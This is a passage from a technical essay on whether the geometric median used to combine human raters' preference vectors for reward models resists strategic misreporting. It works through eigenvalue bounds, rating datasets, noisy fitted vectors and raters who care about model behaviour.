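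It is exact in every dimension. The missing step is a form of the Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices with positive eigenvalues. *Trajectory-Wise Certification for Vector-Field Mirror Descent with Deterministic Finite Differences* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, uses it to limit the angle between an arrow and its image under such a matrix. The argument is short. Let μ and L be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H. Any eigenvalue λ lies between them, so (λ − μ)(L − λ) is at least zero, which rearranges to

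λ² + μL ≤ (μ + L)λ.

For an arrow u of length 1, uᵀHu is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and ‖Hu‖² is the average of their squares with the same weights. Averaging the inequality gives

‖Hu‖² + μL ≤ (μ + L) uᵀHu.

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the left side is at least 2√(μL) ‖Hu‖. Dividing through,

‖Hu‖ / (uᵀHu) ≤ (μ + L) / (2√(μL)) = (1 + Λ) / (2√Λ).

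The skewness therefore cannot exceed the lower limit in Proposition 2, and the theorem's α has a closed form:

α = (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1.

| Λ | α | Upper limit in Proposition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 300% |
| 10 | 74% | 900% |
| 100 | 405% | 9,900% |

An α of 25 per cent allows a gain of up to 1.25. Mild inequality in resistance has little effect, since α is only about 0.1 per cent when the strongest resistance is 10 per cent above the weakest. Only the largest and smallest eigenvalues affect α, so adding features with intermediate resistance does not change it.

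### What kind of disagreement makes α large?

Λ is a property of a matrix that few developers will ever have looked at. It also has a more direct meaning in terms of what the raters disagree about. Each rater contributes (1/r)(I − uuᵀ) to H, where u now stands for the arrow of length 1 from the median to that rater. Let c be the average of 1/r. Then

H = c(I − M), where M is the average of (1/r)uuᵀ divided by c.

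Each matrix uuᵀ has diagonal entries that add up to 1, so the diagonal entries of M add up to 1 as well. They divide the crowd's disagreement among perpendicular directions. A direction's share is large when most raters lie roughly along it, on either side of the median, and raters near the median count for more because of the factor 1/r. The crowd resists movement least in the direction with the largest share, and

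Λ = (1 − smallest share) / (1 − largest share).

In five dimensions, if disagreement is equal in every direction, each direction has a share of 0.2, so Λ is 1 and α is zero. If one direction has a share of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, Λ is 2.25 and α is 8 per cent. If the top share is 0.9 and the others are 0.025 each, Λ is 9.75 and α is 72 per cent.

With thousands of dimensions, the smallest share of the disagreement in any direction is close to zero, and Λ is roughly 1 divided by the share outside the top direction. The Λ values of 2, 4, 10 and 100 in the table then correspond to top shares of 50, 75, 90 and 99 per cent. In any number of dimensions, if no direction has more than half of the disagreement, Λ is at most 2 and α is at most about 6 per cent. Raters who disagree equally over two unrelated issues, and over nothing else, reach this limit. For α to exceed 25 per cent,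 one direction must account for more than three quarters of the disagreement.

The direction can combine several features. If raters who want more caution also tend to want shorter answers and more disclaimers, the three features may form one axis that accounts for a large share of the disagreement. If raters instead judge model outputs on many separate grounds, their disagreement would be spread across many directions, and the theorem's bound would be very close to 1.

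In the four-camp crowd with X = 10, the detail direction accounts for 99 per cent of the disagreement. The formula gives Λ = 100 and a gain of 5.05, matching the direct calculation in the previous section. The theorem does not cover this crowd, because camps that occupy four exact points have no density. Blurring the camps slightly and adding three or more dimensions with little disagreement would give a crowd that the theorem does cover, with an α of about the same size.

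### An experiment with normal distributions

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also used a simulation to search for false reports that would benefit strategic voters. They drew 500,000 vectors from a two-dimensional normal distribution with variance c on one axis and 1/c on the other, so the crowd's spread is c times as large on the long axis as on the short one. They gave 1 per cent of the voting power to 5,000 strategic voters who all had the same target and so act like one rater with a very large weight. To choose a target where lying might help, they found the most extreme result that these voters could achieve on each axis and combined the two extremes into one vector. They then tried a grid of possible reports near the target and kept the one that worked best for the strategic voters.

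The gain rises with c. The plot runs to c = 40, and its α axis is marked only up to 0.15, so strategic voters gained a fairly modest advantage even when the crowd was very elongated.

The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test it directly. It uses two dimensions, fewer than the five in Assumption 1, and a fixed 1 per cent of the vote, which does not shrink as the number of raters grows. The paper notes that when any such search finds no strong attack, one may still exist.

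We can use the formula for α to judge how much this search could have missed. For their normal distribution, integrating the definition of H gives a Λ of about 2.7 when c is 10 and about 4.1 when c is 40. This makes α 13 per cent at c = 10 and 26 per cent at c = 40. Their target is the corner of the rectangle that just encloses the ellipse. This corner is slightly outside the ellipse, where the gain is below its maximum. In the ellipse approximation, the best lie for that target gains about 9 per cent at c = 10 and 18 per cent at c = 40, which is roughly consistent with the scale of their plot. The strategic voters would have gained more with a target closer to the ellipse, in the worst direction.

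These values of Λ are low for such elongated crowds. A normal distribution spread ten times as widely on one axis as on the other has a Λ of 2.7, while the four camps with X = 10 have the same ratio of spreads and a Λ of 100. The normal distribution's Λ is lower because it has many raters near its centre, in all directions from it, who strongly resist movement of the median, whereas the four camps have nobody there. As c grows, the normal distribution's Λ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of c. A wide range of views on one issue is therefore much less of a problem than two camps with an empty space between them.

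### A large percentage of a small distance

As with the four camps, α can be large even when the differences in distance are tiny. Suppose the five-dimensional crowd, in which one direction has 0.9 of the disagreement, has 1,000 raters, all at distance 1 from the median. The eigenvalues of H are 0.1 and 0.975, so one more rater's achievable set extends about 0.01 from the centre along the disputed direction and 0.001 along each of the others.

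For this crowd α is 72 per cent, but the gain again shrinks as the target moves away from the honest result. In the worst direction, the gain is about 1.70 at a distance of 0.0001, 1.36 at 0.001 and 1.04 at 0.01.

Now take a rater whose target is 1 away, like those of the other members of the crowd. Every result the rater can bring about lies within a set 0.02 across, so the gain is at most about 2 per cent. That figure assumes that honesty leads to one end of the set and the best lie to the other, which never happens. For a distant target, the most that a lie can save is

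(a − b)² / (4(a + b)),

where a and b are the longest and shortest distances from the centre of the ellipsoid to its surface. Here this comes to 0.0018, or just under 0.2 per cent of the distance to the target.

Recruiting more raters from the same population reduces this saving but not α. With 10,000 raters instead of 1,000, every length in the achievable set shrinks to a tenth, and so does the largest saving that a rater with a distant target can get by lying. The limit of 72 per cent stays the same because the ellipsoid keeps its shape. For a developer who cares about how far one liar can move the reward model, the size of the set matters, so recruiting more raters helps.

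The geometry behind the five-dimension condition also implies that if the strategic rater's target comes from the same distribution as the other reports, the gain tends to 1 as the crowd grows, whatever the value of α. This is true even for the rater whose target is closest to the median. The nearest of V such targets is typically about V^(−1/d) from the median, while the achievable set is only about 1/V across. In five dimensions, the ratio of the set's width to that distance therefore shrinks like V^(−4/5). This result holds for raters who care equally about every direction, as the theorem assumes throughout.

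## Do raters' labels supply the vectors that the theorem assumes?

The theorem assumes a large number of vectors drawn independently from a smooth distribution, but developers collect labels, such as scores out of four or clicks on the better of two answers. They can get vectors by asking each rater to score several attributes of an answer, or by fitting a vector to each rater's comparisons. The theorem doesn't apply to attribute scores, because too few raters score each answer and the scale is too coarse. Fitted vectors come closer to meeting its assumptions, but when a rater has given only twenty or thirty labels, the fitted vector depends on which questions the rater was asked as well as on what the rater values.

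### Three raters and five scores

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an open dataset from Nvidia in which raters score each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The five scores form a vector, but it describes one response, not the weight the rater generally gives each attribute. The geometry is the same, because a rater may want the agreed scores for that response to match their own and may misreport to bring them closer.

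Three raters score each response, and two more join if the helpfulness scores differ by more than 2, for an average of 3.41 raters. The developers then keep the three sets of scores that agree best. A strategic rater among those three has only two others alongside them, whereas the theorem describes what happens as the number of others grows without limit.

When a strategic rater is grouped with only two others, the theorem's α gives no useful limit on the gain. The other two reports always lie on a line, so the smallest eigenvalue of H is zero and the formula gives an infinite α. The true limit on the gain in a group of three is about 1.15, but each rater still has a lot of influence. If the other two score a response (3, 3, 4, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 4, 2, 2), their reports are 2.2 apart, and the third rater can put the geometric median at either report or anywhere between them.

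HelpSteer2 deals with outliers by filtering scores rather than using the geometric median. Nvidia trains its reward model to minimise squared error, which pushes predictions towards the average score. The filter gives raters a separate reason to misreport. Suppose two raters give a response 1 and 2 for helpfulness and a third thinks it deserves 4. An honest 4 is more than 2 points above the lowest score, so two more raters join. If they also give 1 and 2, the three scores that agree best exclude the 4, and their average is at most 1.67. If the third rater instead reports a more moderate 3, no extra raters join and the average is 2.

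The filter also removed some of the disagreement between raters from the data. Nvidia and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations, including those of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.47 in the first collection to 0.79 in the final data, partly because the instructions were clearer and partly because dissenting annotations were removed. Scores kept because they agree with others are not independent draws from the raters' views.

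*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset in the series, dropped the attributes. Raters instead gave one overall preference per comparison on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Three to five raters again judged each comparison, and the developers kept the labels from three. Because each rater gives only one number per comparison, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median.

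### When many raters report the same vector

Five attributes would just meet the theorem's minimum of five dimensions, but a scale from 0 to 4 allows only 3,125 different vectors. Raters will often submit identical vectors, especially for easy responses. In HelpSteer2, for example, the average coherence score is 3.64 out of 4. The theorem's smoothness assumption rules out such ties, but it is easy to show that they can either increase or decrease what a rater gains by lying.

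Suppose k of the other raters report the same vector, and let P be the length of the remaining others' combined pull at that point. The k identical reports can together hold the median in place against a pull of up to k units. The strategic rater adds at most one unit, so if

k > P + 1,

the median stays on the shared vector whatever that rater reports. No lie can help. This always happens when the identical reports make up more than half of the total, which means that in a group of three, two matching reports settle the matter. In larger groups a smaller cluster is often enough, because the other pulls partly cancel. If 79 raters pull in random directions, their combined pull is typically about √79, or 9 units, so 20 identical reports out of 100 would hold the median against any one rater.

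A cluster that is slightly too small has the opposite effect. Suppose 20 of 100 other raters share a vector that lies 0.05 from the median of all 100, and the remaining 80 are at distance 1 and resist the median's movement equally in all five dimensions. Because the cluster is so close, it strongly resists sideways movement. The eigenvalues of H are 0.64 along the line between the cluster and the median and 4.64 across it, so α is about 53 per cent, compared with zero without the cluster.

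A finer scale makes ties rarer, since eleven steps on each of five attributes allow 161,051 different vectors. Finer grades also carry more information, if the method of combining them can use it. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used some workers' answers to predict the distribution of the others' answers, either with a simple average adjusted towards a typical distribution or with a neural network trained on other questions.

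To match the average, the network needed 54 per cent fewer people on the 11-point scale and 44 per cent fewer when the researchers collapsed the answers to five points. With yes-or-no answers, it needed about 17 people where the average needed 18. The average uses only the share of people at or below each point on the scale, while a network can learn, for instance, that one worker always scores harshly. Kagrecha and colleagues point out that several large developers collect graded comparisons and then train on little more than which answer was preferred. With losses resembling those used for reward models, the network needed 36 per cent fewer people on the 11-point scale and 29 per cent fewer on the five-point scale.

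These savings require the same people to answer every question, which is rare in preference datasets, and the study did not train a reward model or include dishonest raters. The geometric median can be analysed because each rater pulls on it with one unit of force. A learned network does not guarantee this, since it can give one rater's answer far more weight than another's.

### Fitting a vector to each rater's comparisons

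*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) fits vectors of the kind the theorem needs. Its model learns features from everyone's comparisons and gives each person a vector of weights, so that the person's reward is the weighted sum of those features. The developer only has to store an anonymous rater number with each comparison. For a new person, the features stay fixed and the model learns only the weights.

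Sharing a small set of features is essential. A reward model with 4,096 features has 4,096 weights per rater, and 25 comparisons can provide information about at most 25 directions in that space. Some vector will then usually fit all 25 labels perfectly, and lengthening it makes the fit even better, so the estimate runs off to infinity. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on a method called LoRe, which gives rater u the reward

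r(output) = e · (B w),

where e is the list of features, the columns of B are a few directions shared by all raters, and w is the rater's own short list of weights. The geometric median would then combine the vectors w, and the theorem would require at least five shared directions.

Accurate vectors need many labels per rater, while the theorem needs many raters, and the two compete for one budget. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With m raters and n labels from each, the bound is roughly proportional to

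√((B + W/n) / m),

where B now stands for how much the average error differs between raters and W for how much it varies within one rater's labels. For a fixed total of labels, this is smallest when every label comes from a different rater. That would be a sensible way to train a shared model, but nobody can fit a five-dimensional vector to one click.

Actual datasets lie in between. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has 40,476 comparisons with three to five labels each, from more than 6,400 raters, so each rater supplied roughly 20 to 30 labels on average. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos, computes each contributor's own score for each video as well as global scores (*Tournesol*, 2021). According to *Solidago* (2022), which describes the platform's scoring software, more than 10,000 users have made more than 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. That is about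 19 comparisons per user, which cover at most 38 videos. If a contributor's vector has one entry per video, about 99.9 per cent of the entries have no direct evidence.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a real set of preference vectors. It uses three datasets in which earlier researchers had learned a vector for each participant: 137 people judging dilemmas for self-driving cars (24 features), 404 people judging who should receive a kidney (8 features), and 19 people allocating donated food (7 features). The average angle between two participants' vectors was 21 degrees in the first dataset and about 60 degrees in the other two. In all three, the geometric median was within 6 degrees of the mean.

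These crowds are small relative to their number of dimensions, and none of them judged language models. Baharav and colleagues also scale every vector to length 1, because length does not affect how a vector ranks outputs. The scaled vectors all lie on the surface of a sphere, so they lack the density that the theorem requires, as do weights that must add up to 1.

### How the questions shape the crowd

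A vector fitted to a rater's labels differs from the rater's true vector by an error that is larger in some directions than in others. Under the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards, fitting the vector is logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features. Liu and colleagues note that such data can identify the vector only in directions that affect reward differences. For example, if the two outputs in every pair are equally cautious, the labels contain no information about the rater's weight on caution.

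Poor coverage causes a milder version of the same problem. Let q be the typical difference between two answers along some axis, and suppose the differences on separate axes are unrelated. With n comparisons, the standard error of the fitted weight on that axis is at least about

2 / (q√n).

With 25 comparisons in which the answers differ by about 1 in detail but only 0.1 in caution, the standard error is at least 0.4 for detail and 4 for caution.

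Now suppose every rater has the same true vector. Their fitted vectors still scatter around it, ten times as widely in caution as in detail, and this scatter affects the geometric median just as real disagreement about caution would. If the errors are normally distributed, the earlier result for a two-dimensional crowd with this shape applies, and α is 13 per cent. If coverage is a hundred times worse for caution than for detail, α rises to about 34 per cent. Raters who all agree could therefore have an incentive to misreport their vectors, purely because of how the developer chose the questions.

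The effect is moderate because normal errors leave no gap around the median. For the same reason, noise can hide a real problem. If raters form two separate camps, noise along the direction they disagree on moves some of the fitted vectors into the space between the camps and makes α smaller.

Developers often reduce noise by pulling uncertain estimates towards a shared value. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, writes each user's weights as G + b, where G is common to everyone and b is the user's own deviation, and penalises large values of b. This helps most when users have supplied few comparisons, but it shrinks deviations most on the qualities that the comparisons measure least well. With the 25 comparisons above and a penalty of half the squared deviation, the fit keeps about 86 per cent of a rater's deviation on detail and 6 per cent of their deviation on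 caution. Raters who disagree about caution would then appear to agree, and the geometric median would be far harder to shift on caution than their views justify.

The shared part G also depends on every rater's labels, so a strategic rater who changes their own labels slightly shifts the other raters' fitted vectors. The definition of strategic gain, however, holds those vectors fixed.

A developer can at least estimate how uncertain each rater's vector is. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) computes a range of plausible weights for each user instead of a single vector. In simulations that followed the method's own assumptions, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true weight about 89 per cent of the time, with either 10 or 25 comparisons. However, the geometric median uses only one point per rater, so the width of the intervals does not affect it.

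Recruiting more raters averages out random errors but not systematic ones. More raters won't correct the error if a penalty shrinks everyone's weight on caution, or if small samples from each rater make every fitted vector too long.

### Equal votes from unequal evidence

Pooled training gives a rater influence in proportion to how many comparisons they label. The geometric median gives every vector the same pull, so a vector estimated from 10 labels counts as much as one estimated from 1,000, even though its standard error is ten times as large. A strategic rater can therefore get as much pull as any other rater by labeling only the minimum number of comparisons needed to estimate a vector. The developer could weight each vector's pull by its number of labels, but raters who label more could then move the result further.

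The imbalance is likely to be greatest when labels come from ordinary users. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study settings like ChatGPT's comparison mode, which sometimes shows a user two answers to their own question and asks which is better. Each user contributes a different number of labels on different topics, and the platform cannot choose their questions or make them repeat a judgement. Cai and Li model carelessness by giving each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. A user chooses a given answer with probability

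1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where p is the proportion of people who prefer that answer. At η = 0 the user is tossing a coin.

Carelessness shortens a rater's fitted vector. If it moves the rater's choice probabilities halfway towards 50 per cent, the fitted vector is about half as long for close comparisons. Rater C from the earlier example, whose vector is (4, 10), would get a fitted vector of about (2, 5). In the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent choices imply stronger preferences, so a careful rater with mild preferences can get the same fitted vector as a careless one with strong preferences.

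### Lying one label at a time

The same feature lets raters exaggerate. Rater A, whose vector is (1, 1), cares mildly about detail and caution. Under the model, A should often choose the answer they like slightly less. If A instead always chooses the answer they like slightly more, the fitted vector is much longer, perhaps (10, 10).

This can change the geometric median. The median's immunity to exaggeration, which *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) also derives, covers reports that move directly away from the median, but A's fitted vector moves away from zero. In that example, the honest median was (4, 2.73), and A's vector moves from (1, 1), below and to the left of it, to (10, 10), above and to the right. A therefore reverses the direction of their pull by answering more decisively, without ever choosing an answer they like less.

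In other respects, labels restrict the rater, who can't enter a vector directly and can only answer the questions they receive. Twenty-five two-way comparisons have about 33 million possible sets of answers, so the rater can choose from at most that many vectors. This allows fine control in two dimensions, but only fewer than six settings per axis in ten. The rater can't shift their vector in directions that the questions don't cover.

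In the three-rater example, the rater who lied wanted the vector (0, 3.46) and gained by reporting (1.5, 2.60), which points 30 degrees away. According to a result that Baharav and colleagues use, two vectors 30 degrees apart favour different answers in 30/180, or one sixth, of comparisons when feature differences are spread evenly over all directions. To tell the same lie through labels, the rater would have to pick the answer they like less in about four comparisons out of 25. They would also need to predict the other raters' reports, know the features and the fitting method, and guess which questions were still to come.

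Honest labeling also differs from the honest report in the theorem. The theorem compares the best lie with a report of exactly t, the rater's target, but a rater who answers honestly gets a fitted vector of t plus an error. A rater who gave some false answers to make the fitted vector exactly t could gain by it, even under a perfectly strategyproof rule.

### Do raters have a stable target at all?

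All of this assumes that each rater has a preference vector that can be inferred from their labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels express no stable preference. They searched two datasets with scores out of 100, PRISM (ratings of chatbot responses) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful prompts are), for cases where the same person had judged very similar material twice.

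In PRISM, about 20 per cent of such pairs (136 of 683) differed by at least 15 points, as did 36 per cent (240 of 673) in PluriHarms. Some differences are hard to explain as changes of mind. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given scores at least 15 points apart to an identical exchange with the same model, and judged that 25 of them reflected no real attitude. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 25 can't be used to estimate how common such ratings are overall.

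Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the combined result. To measure the consistency of each rater in PluriHarms, they compared the variance of the rater's scores within one type of harm with the variance in random groups of the same rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were on average 13.2 points higher than the other half's. The researchers also simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority vote for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

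The 18.6 per cent figure is hard to match with the counts in the paper's appendix, where 17 prompts flip if only the more consistent raters vote and 11 flip if only the less consistent ones do. If the figure covers only the 17 flips, there were about 91 prompts. If it combines both counts, there were about 150, and removing the less consistent raters flipped only 11 per cent of them. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because a rater who sees large differences in severity between prompts of the same type will score as inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

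A rater with no stable preference has no target, so their strategic gain is undefined, but their labels still affect the median. If raters pick answers at random, the vectors fitted to their labels are scattered around zero. Unless the median is already close to zero, each of these vectors typically pulls it with one full unit of force towards a reward model that scores all answers alike. If most raters answered this way, the geometric median would end up near zero, however strongly the rest felt. The 13-point gap suggests a further difficulty, since the errors of unstable raters in PluriHarms leaned towards calling prompts harmless, and adding more raters of the same kind would not correct that.

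## What if raters care about the model's behaviour rather than distance between vectors?

The theorem measures a rater's gain by the distance from the aggregate vector to the rater's target. But raters use the finished model, and two aggregates at the same distance from a rater's target can produce quite different answers. If raters care about some directions more than others, most of the geometric argument still holds, but α can become much larger. If the model always gives its top-scoring answer, or if a rater wants as much as possible of some quality, distance to a target can be the wrong measure altogether.

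### Directions that matter more

El-Mhamdi and colleagues extend their theorem to raters who weigh directions unequally. Such a rater wants to minimise

‖S(z − t)‖

instead of ‖z − t‖, where z is the aggregate and t is the target. S is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and the largest of these belong to the directions the rater cares about most. Take S = diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An error of 0.1 in the weight on detail then bothers the rater as much as an error of 0.2 in the weight on caution. The strategic gain is the same ratio as before, with both distances measured in this way.

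Theorem 3 in the paper states that, for this rater, the geometric median is asymptotically α-strategyproof with α equal to the skewness of

S⁻¹HS⁻¹.

The paper only sketches the proof, which reuses the argument about angles. Multiplying every point by S turns the rater's weighted distance into ordinary distance. If an honest report puts the result at δ from the crowd's median, the target lies in the direction Hδ from that result, and the stretch turns this direction into y = SHδ. The perpendicular to the stretched achievable set points along S⁻¹H(Hδ), which equals S⁻¹HS⁻¹y. The gain is therefore at most 1/cos φ, where φ is the angle between y and S⁻¹HS⁻¹y, and skewness is defined by the widest such angle.

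When S and H have the same axes, S⁻¹HS⁻¹ divides the crowd's resistance along each axis by the square of the rater's weight on it. Suppose the whole crowd is at distance 1 from the median, with 80 per cent on the detail axis and 20 per cent on the caution axis, and each group split evenly between the two sides. Each rater resists only movement at right angles to their own direction from the median, so H is diag(0.2, 0.8). Skewness doesn't depend on overall scale, so diag(1, 4) gives the same α. The crowd is polarised on detail and resists changes to it a quarter as strongly as changes to caution.

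A rater who cares equally about both features has Λ = 4 and an α of 25 per cent, as before. If the rater cares twice as much about detail as about caution, S = diag(2, 1) and the matrix becomes diag(1/4, 4), so Λ is 16 and α is 112 per cent. If the rater cares twice as much about caution as about detail, S = diag(1, 2) and the matrix becomes the identity, so α is zero.

An honest report divides the rater's one unit of pull according to how far the result is from the target on each axis, regardless of how much the rater cares about each. The rater who cares most about detail would rather put more of the pull on detail, and the crowd's weak resistance there makes this worthwhile. For the rater who cares twice as much about caution, that extra importance exactly offsets the crowd's stronger resistance on caution. If that rater cared four times as much about caution, α would be back at 25 per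 cent and the best lie would overstate caution instead.

An evenly spread crowd no longer guarantees honesty either. If H is the identity, the rater with S = diag(2, 1) has an α of 25 per cent. The earlier limit of about 6 per cent, for crowds where no direction accounts for more than half of the disagreement, therefore applies only to raters who care equally about every direction.

The effects of polarisation and importance multiply. In the four-camp crowd with X = 10, a rater who cares equally about detail and caution can gain a factor of up to 5.05. If they care three times as much about detail, the limit is about 15. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the geometric median is unsuitable when most voters care strongly about a highly polarised direction. The ratio alone does not support so strong a conclusion, because raters with distant targets still gain almost nothing in a large crowd.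 The earlier inequality, gain ≤ 1 + W/d, needs only the triangle inequality, so it also holds for weighted distances.

### Stretching the space before taking the median

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose the skewed geometric median as a remedy. The developer multiplies every reported vector by a matrix Σ, takes the geometric median, and multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹ to return to the original scale. Theorem 3 also covers this rule, with H replaced by H^Σ, the curvature matrix of the average distance after stretching by Σ.

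The rater's α is zero when S⁻¹H^ΣS⁻¹ is a multiple of the identity, which requires H^Σ to be proportional to S². The paper's appendix derives this condition, and its example is consistent with it, but the main text prints H^Σ = S^(1/2), apparently by mistake. With S = diag(1, 2), the printed version would give an α of 14 per cent.

The remedy works for the crowd with 80 per cent of raters on the detail axis. Let the developer stretch that axis by a factor a. Then

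H^Σ = diag(0.2a², 0.8/a),

and the two entries are equal when a³ = 4, so a is about 1.59. The stretch makes a step in detail count for more, so the raters on the caution axis resist it more strongly. It also puts the raters on the detail axis further away, which weakens their resistance to changes in caution. The paper describes the remedy informally as weakening pulls along polarised directions, but here the stretch strengthens pulls along the detail axis by a factor of 1.59. It still reduces one rater's reach there, because resistance grows by the square of that factor.

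| Rater's weights on detail and caution | α with the ordinary median | α with detail stretched by 1.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 and 1 | 112% | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 0% | 25% |

Stretching removes the incentive for the rater with equal weights and reduces it for the rater who cares most about detail, but it creates one for the rater who cares most about caution. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that if two raters' matrices S are not proportional, no skewed geometric median is asymptotically strategyproof for both. They leave open which Σ gives the smallest α that holds for everyone. For these three raters, no stretch along the detail axis can do better than 25 per cent.

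Even for a single S, the paper leaves open whether a suitable Σ always exists, whether it is unique and how to compute it in general. Stretching the space can move the median and changes every rater's distance and direction from it, so H^Σ depends on Σ in a complicated way.

The four-camp crowd shows that the remedy can fail completely. In two dimensions, stretching changes how strongly each rater resists sideways movement, but it doesn't change the direction of that resistance once the result is back on the original scale. The four camps lie on two lines through the centre. For a rater with equal weights, α is smallest when both lines count equally, and they already do. So when X is 10, no choice of Σ can bring this rater's maximum gain below 5.05. The theorem doesn't cover this crowd, so whether the remedy can fail completely remains open for the crowds the theorem does cover.

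### From vectors to answers

S need not describe a rater's personal tastes. It can also come from how the trained model turns weights into answers.

When developers train a language model on a reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero only when they are the same. If the aggregate vector is g and π₀ is the original model, ideal training produces a model π_g that gives each answer a probability proportional to

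π₀(answer) · exp(g · features(answer) / β).

Suppose a rater with target t judges models by the same standard, so that they value high rewards under their own vector but share the developer's penalty. Their ideal model is then π_t. The formula for π_t also expresses the rater's reward for an answer as β times log(π_t/π₀), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Putting this into the rater's valuation of any model π cancels π₀ and leaves

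value of π = constant − β · KL(π, π_t).

The rater's loss from getting π_g instead of their ideal model is therefore exactly β · KL(π_g, π_t), averaged over prompts. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove this identity in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, a paper on which pairs of answers are most worth labeling.

Han and colleagues also show that near the ideal model the divergence behaves like a squared distance. For the linear reward model, this gives

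loss ≈ (g − t)ᵀ C (g − t) / (2β),

where C is the covariance matrix of the answers' features, computed separately for each prompt under π_t and then averaged. The loss is proportional to ‖S(g − t)‖² with S² = C, so Theorem 3 applies near the target. A direction matters to the rater to the extent that the model's possible answers to the same prompt differ along it. If all answers to a prompt are equally cautious, the weight on caution has no effect on which one the model gives.

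If raters care about behaviour, how easily a crowd can be exploited depends partly on how the model's answers vary. In the example with H = diag(1, 4), suppose the answers vary twice as much in detail as in caution. Every rater then has S proportional to diag(2, 1), even if none of them feels strongly about detail, and α is 112 per cent. Since a rater's loss grows with the square of the distance, the best lie could reduce it by a factor of up to 2.125², or about 4.5. If the answers instead varied twice as much in caution, nobody would gain by lying.

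For the geometric median to be asymptotically strategyproof for these raters, H must be proportional to C. H describes how the raters disagree and C describes how the model's answers vary, so there is no particular reason to expect this. With thousands of features, the mismatch could be very large. If H is the same in every direction but answers vary 100 times as much along some directions as along others, Λ is 10,000 and the maximum gain in weighted distance is about 50.

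Errors in fitting the vectors can produce such a mismatch. In the earlier example, the raters all agreed but their comparisons covered caution ten times less well than detail, and α was 13 per cent for a rater who weighs both directions equally. If the trained model's answers also vary ten times as much in detail as in caution, raters who care about its behaviour have S = diag(10, 1), and α rises to about 210 per cent. These raters gain by overstating their disagreement about detail, because the fitting errors lie mostly along caution, which hardly affects the answers.

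A skewed median can deal with this. The developer can estimate C from the model's own answers and set Σ to its square root, so that distances between vectors reflect differences in behaviour. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' formula for H^Σ implies that α is then the skewness of the ordinary curvature matrix of the stretched vectors. This skewness need not be zero, but the stretching removes the part of α that comes from a mismatch of scales. In the example with fitting errors, the stretched vectors scatter equally in both directions, so α falls from 210 per cent to zero.

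The same Σ suits all raters only if they have roughly the same C. Each rater's C depends on their ideal model, so raters whose ideal models are far apart can have different Cs. It also depends on which prompts they care about. A doctor who mainly wants good medical answers and a novelist who mainly wants good fiction would average the covariance over different prompts, so the result that no stretch suits everyone would apply to them.

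The squared distance approximates the loss accurately only near the target. For example, suppose a prompt has two answers with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the original model gives each a probability of one half. With β = 1, a target of (1, 0.2) and an aggregate of (0.5, 0.5), the exact loss is 0.078, while the formula gives 0.068. Han and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the loss always lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) derives a similar upper bound based on the squared error in the reward. Both results limit how much the loss can grow with distance, but neither determines the ratio of two losses precisely enough to extend Theorem 3 to distant targets.

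For distant targets, the gradient of the loss is more useful. The exact loss has gradient C(g − t)/β with respect to g, where C is now computed under the deployed model. Because the loss changes smoothly with g, a rater who can move the aggregate by only 0.001 can change their loss by at most about 0.001 times the length of this gradient, whether or not they lie. A small β makes the gradient larger and weakens this limit.

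### When the model always gives its top answer

As β approaches zero, the trained model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Some systems do this directly by generating several answers and showing the one with the highest reward. The model's behaviour then no longer changes smoothly with the aggregate. A small change in the aggregate usually has no effect, but it can switch which answer the model gives if the top two answers have almost the same score.

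Consider a prompt with two possible answers, a detailed one with features (1, 0) and a cautious one with features (0, 1). A strategic rater with target (1, 0.2) values the detailed answer at 1 and the cautious one at 0.2. The other 2,000 raters are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on their geometric median at (0.4993, 0.5007). At that median, the cautious answer scores 0.0014 higher than the detailed one. Because the other raters resist movement equally in both directions, the strategic rater can move the median by 0.001 in any direction, and α is zero.

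| Report | Resulting aggregate | Distance to target | Answer given | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2), the honest report | (0.500157, 0.500185) | 0.58306 | Cautious | 0.2 |
| (100.5, −99.5) | (0.500007, 0.499993) | 0.58309 | Detailed | 1 |

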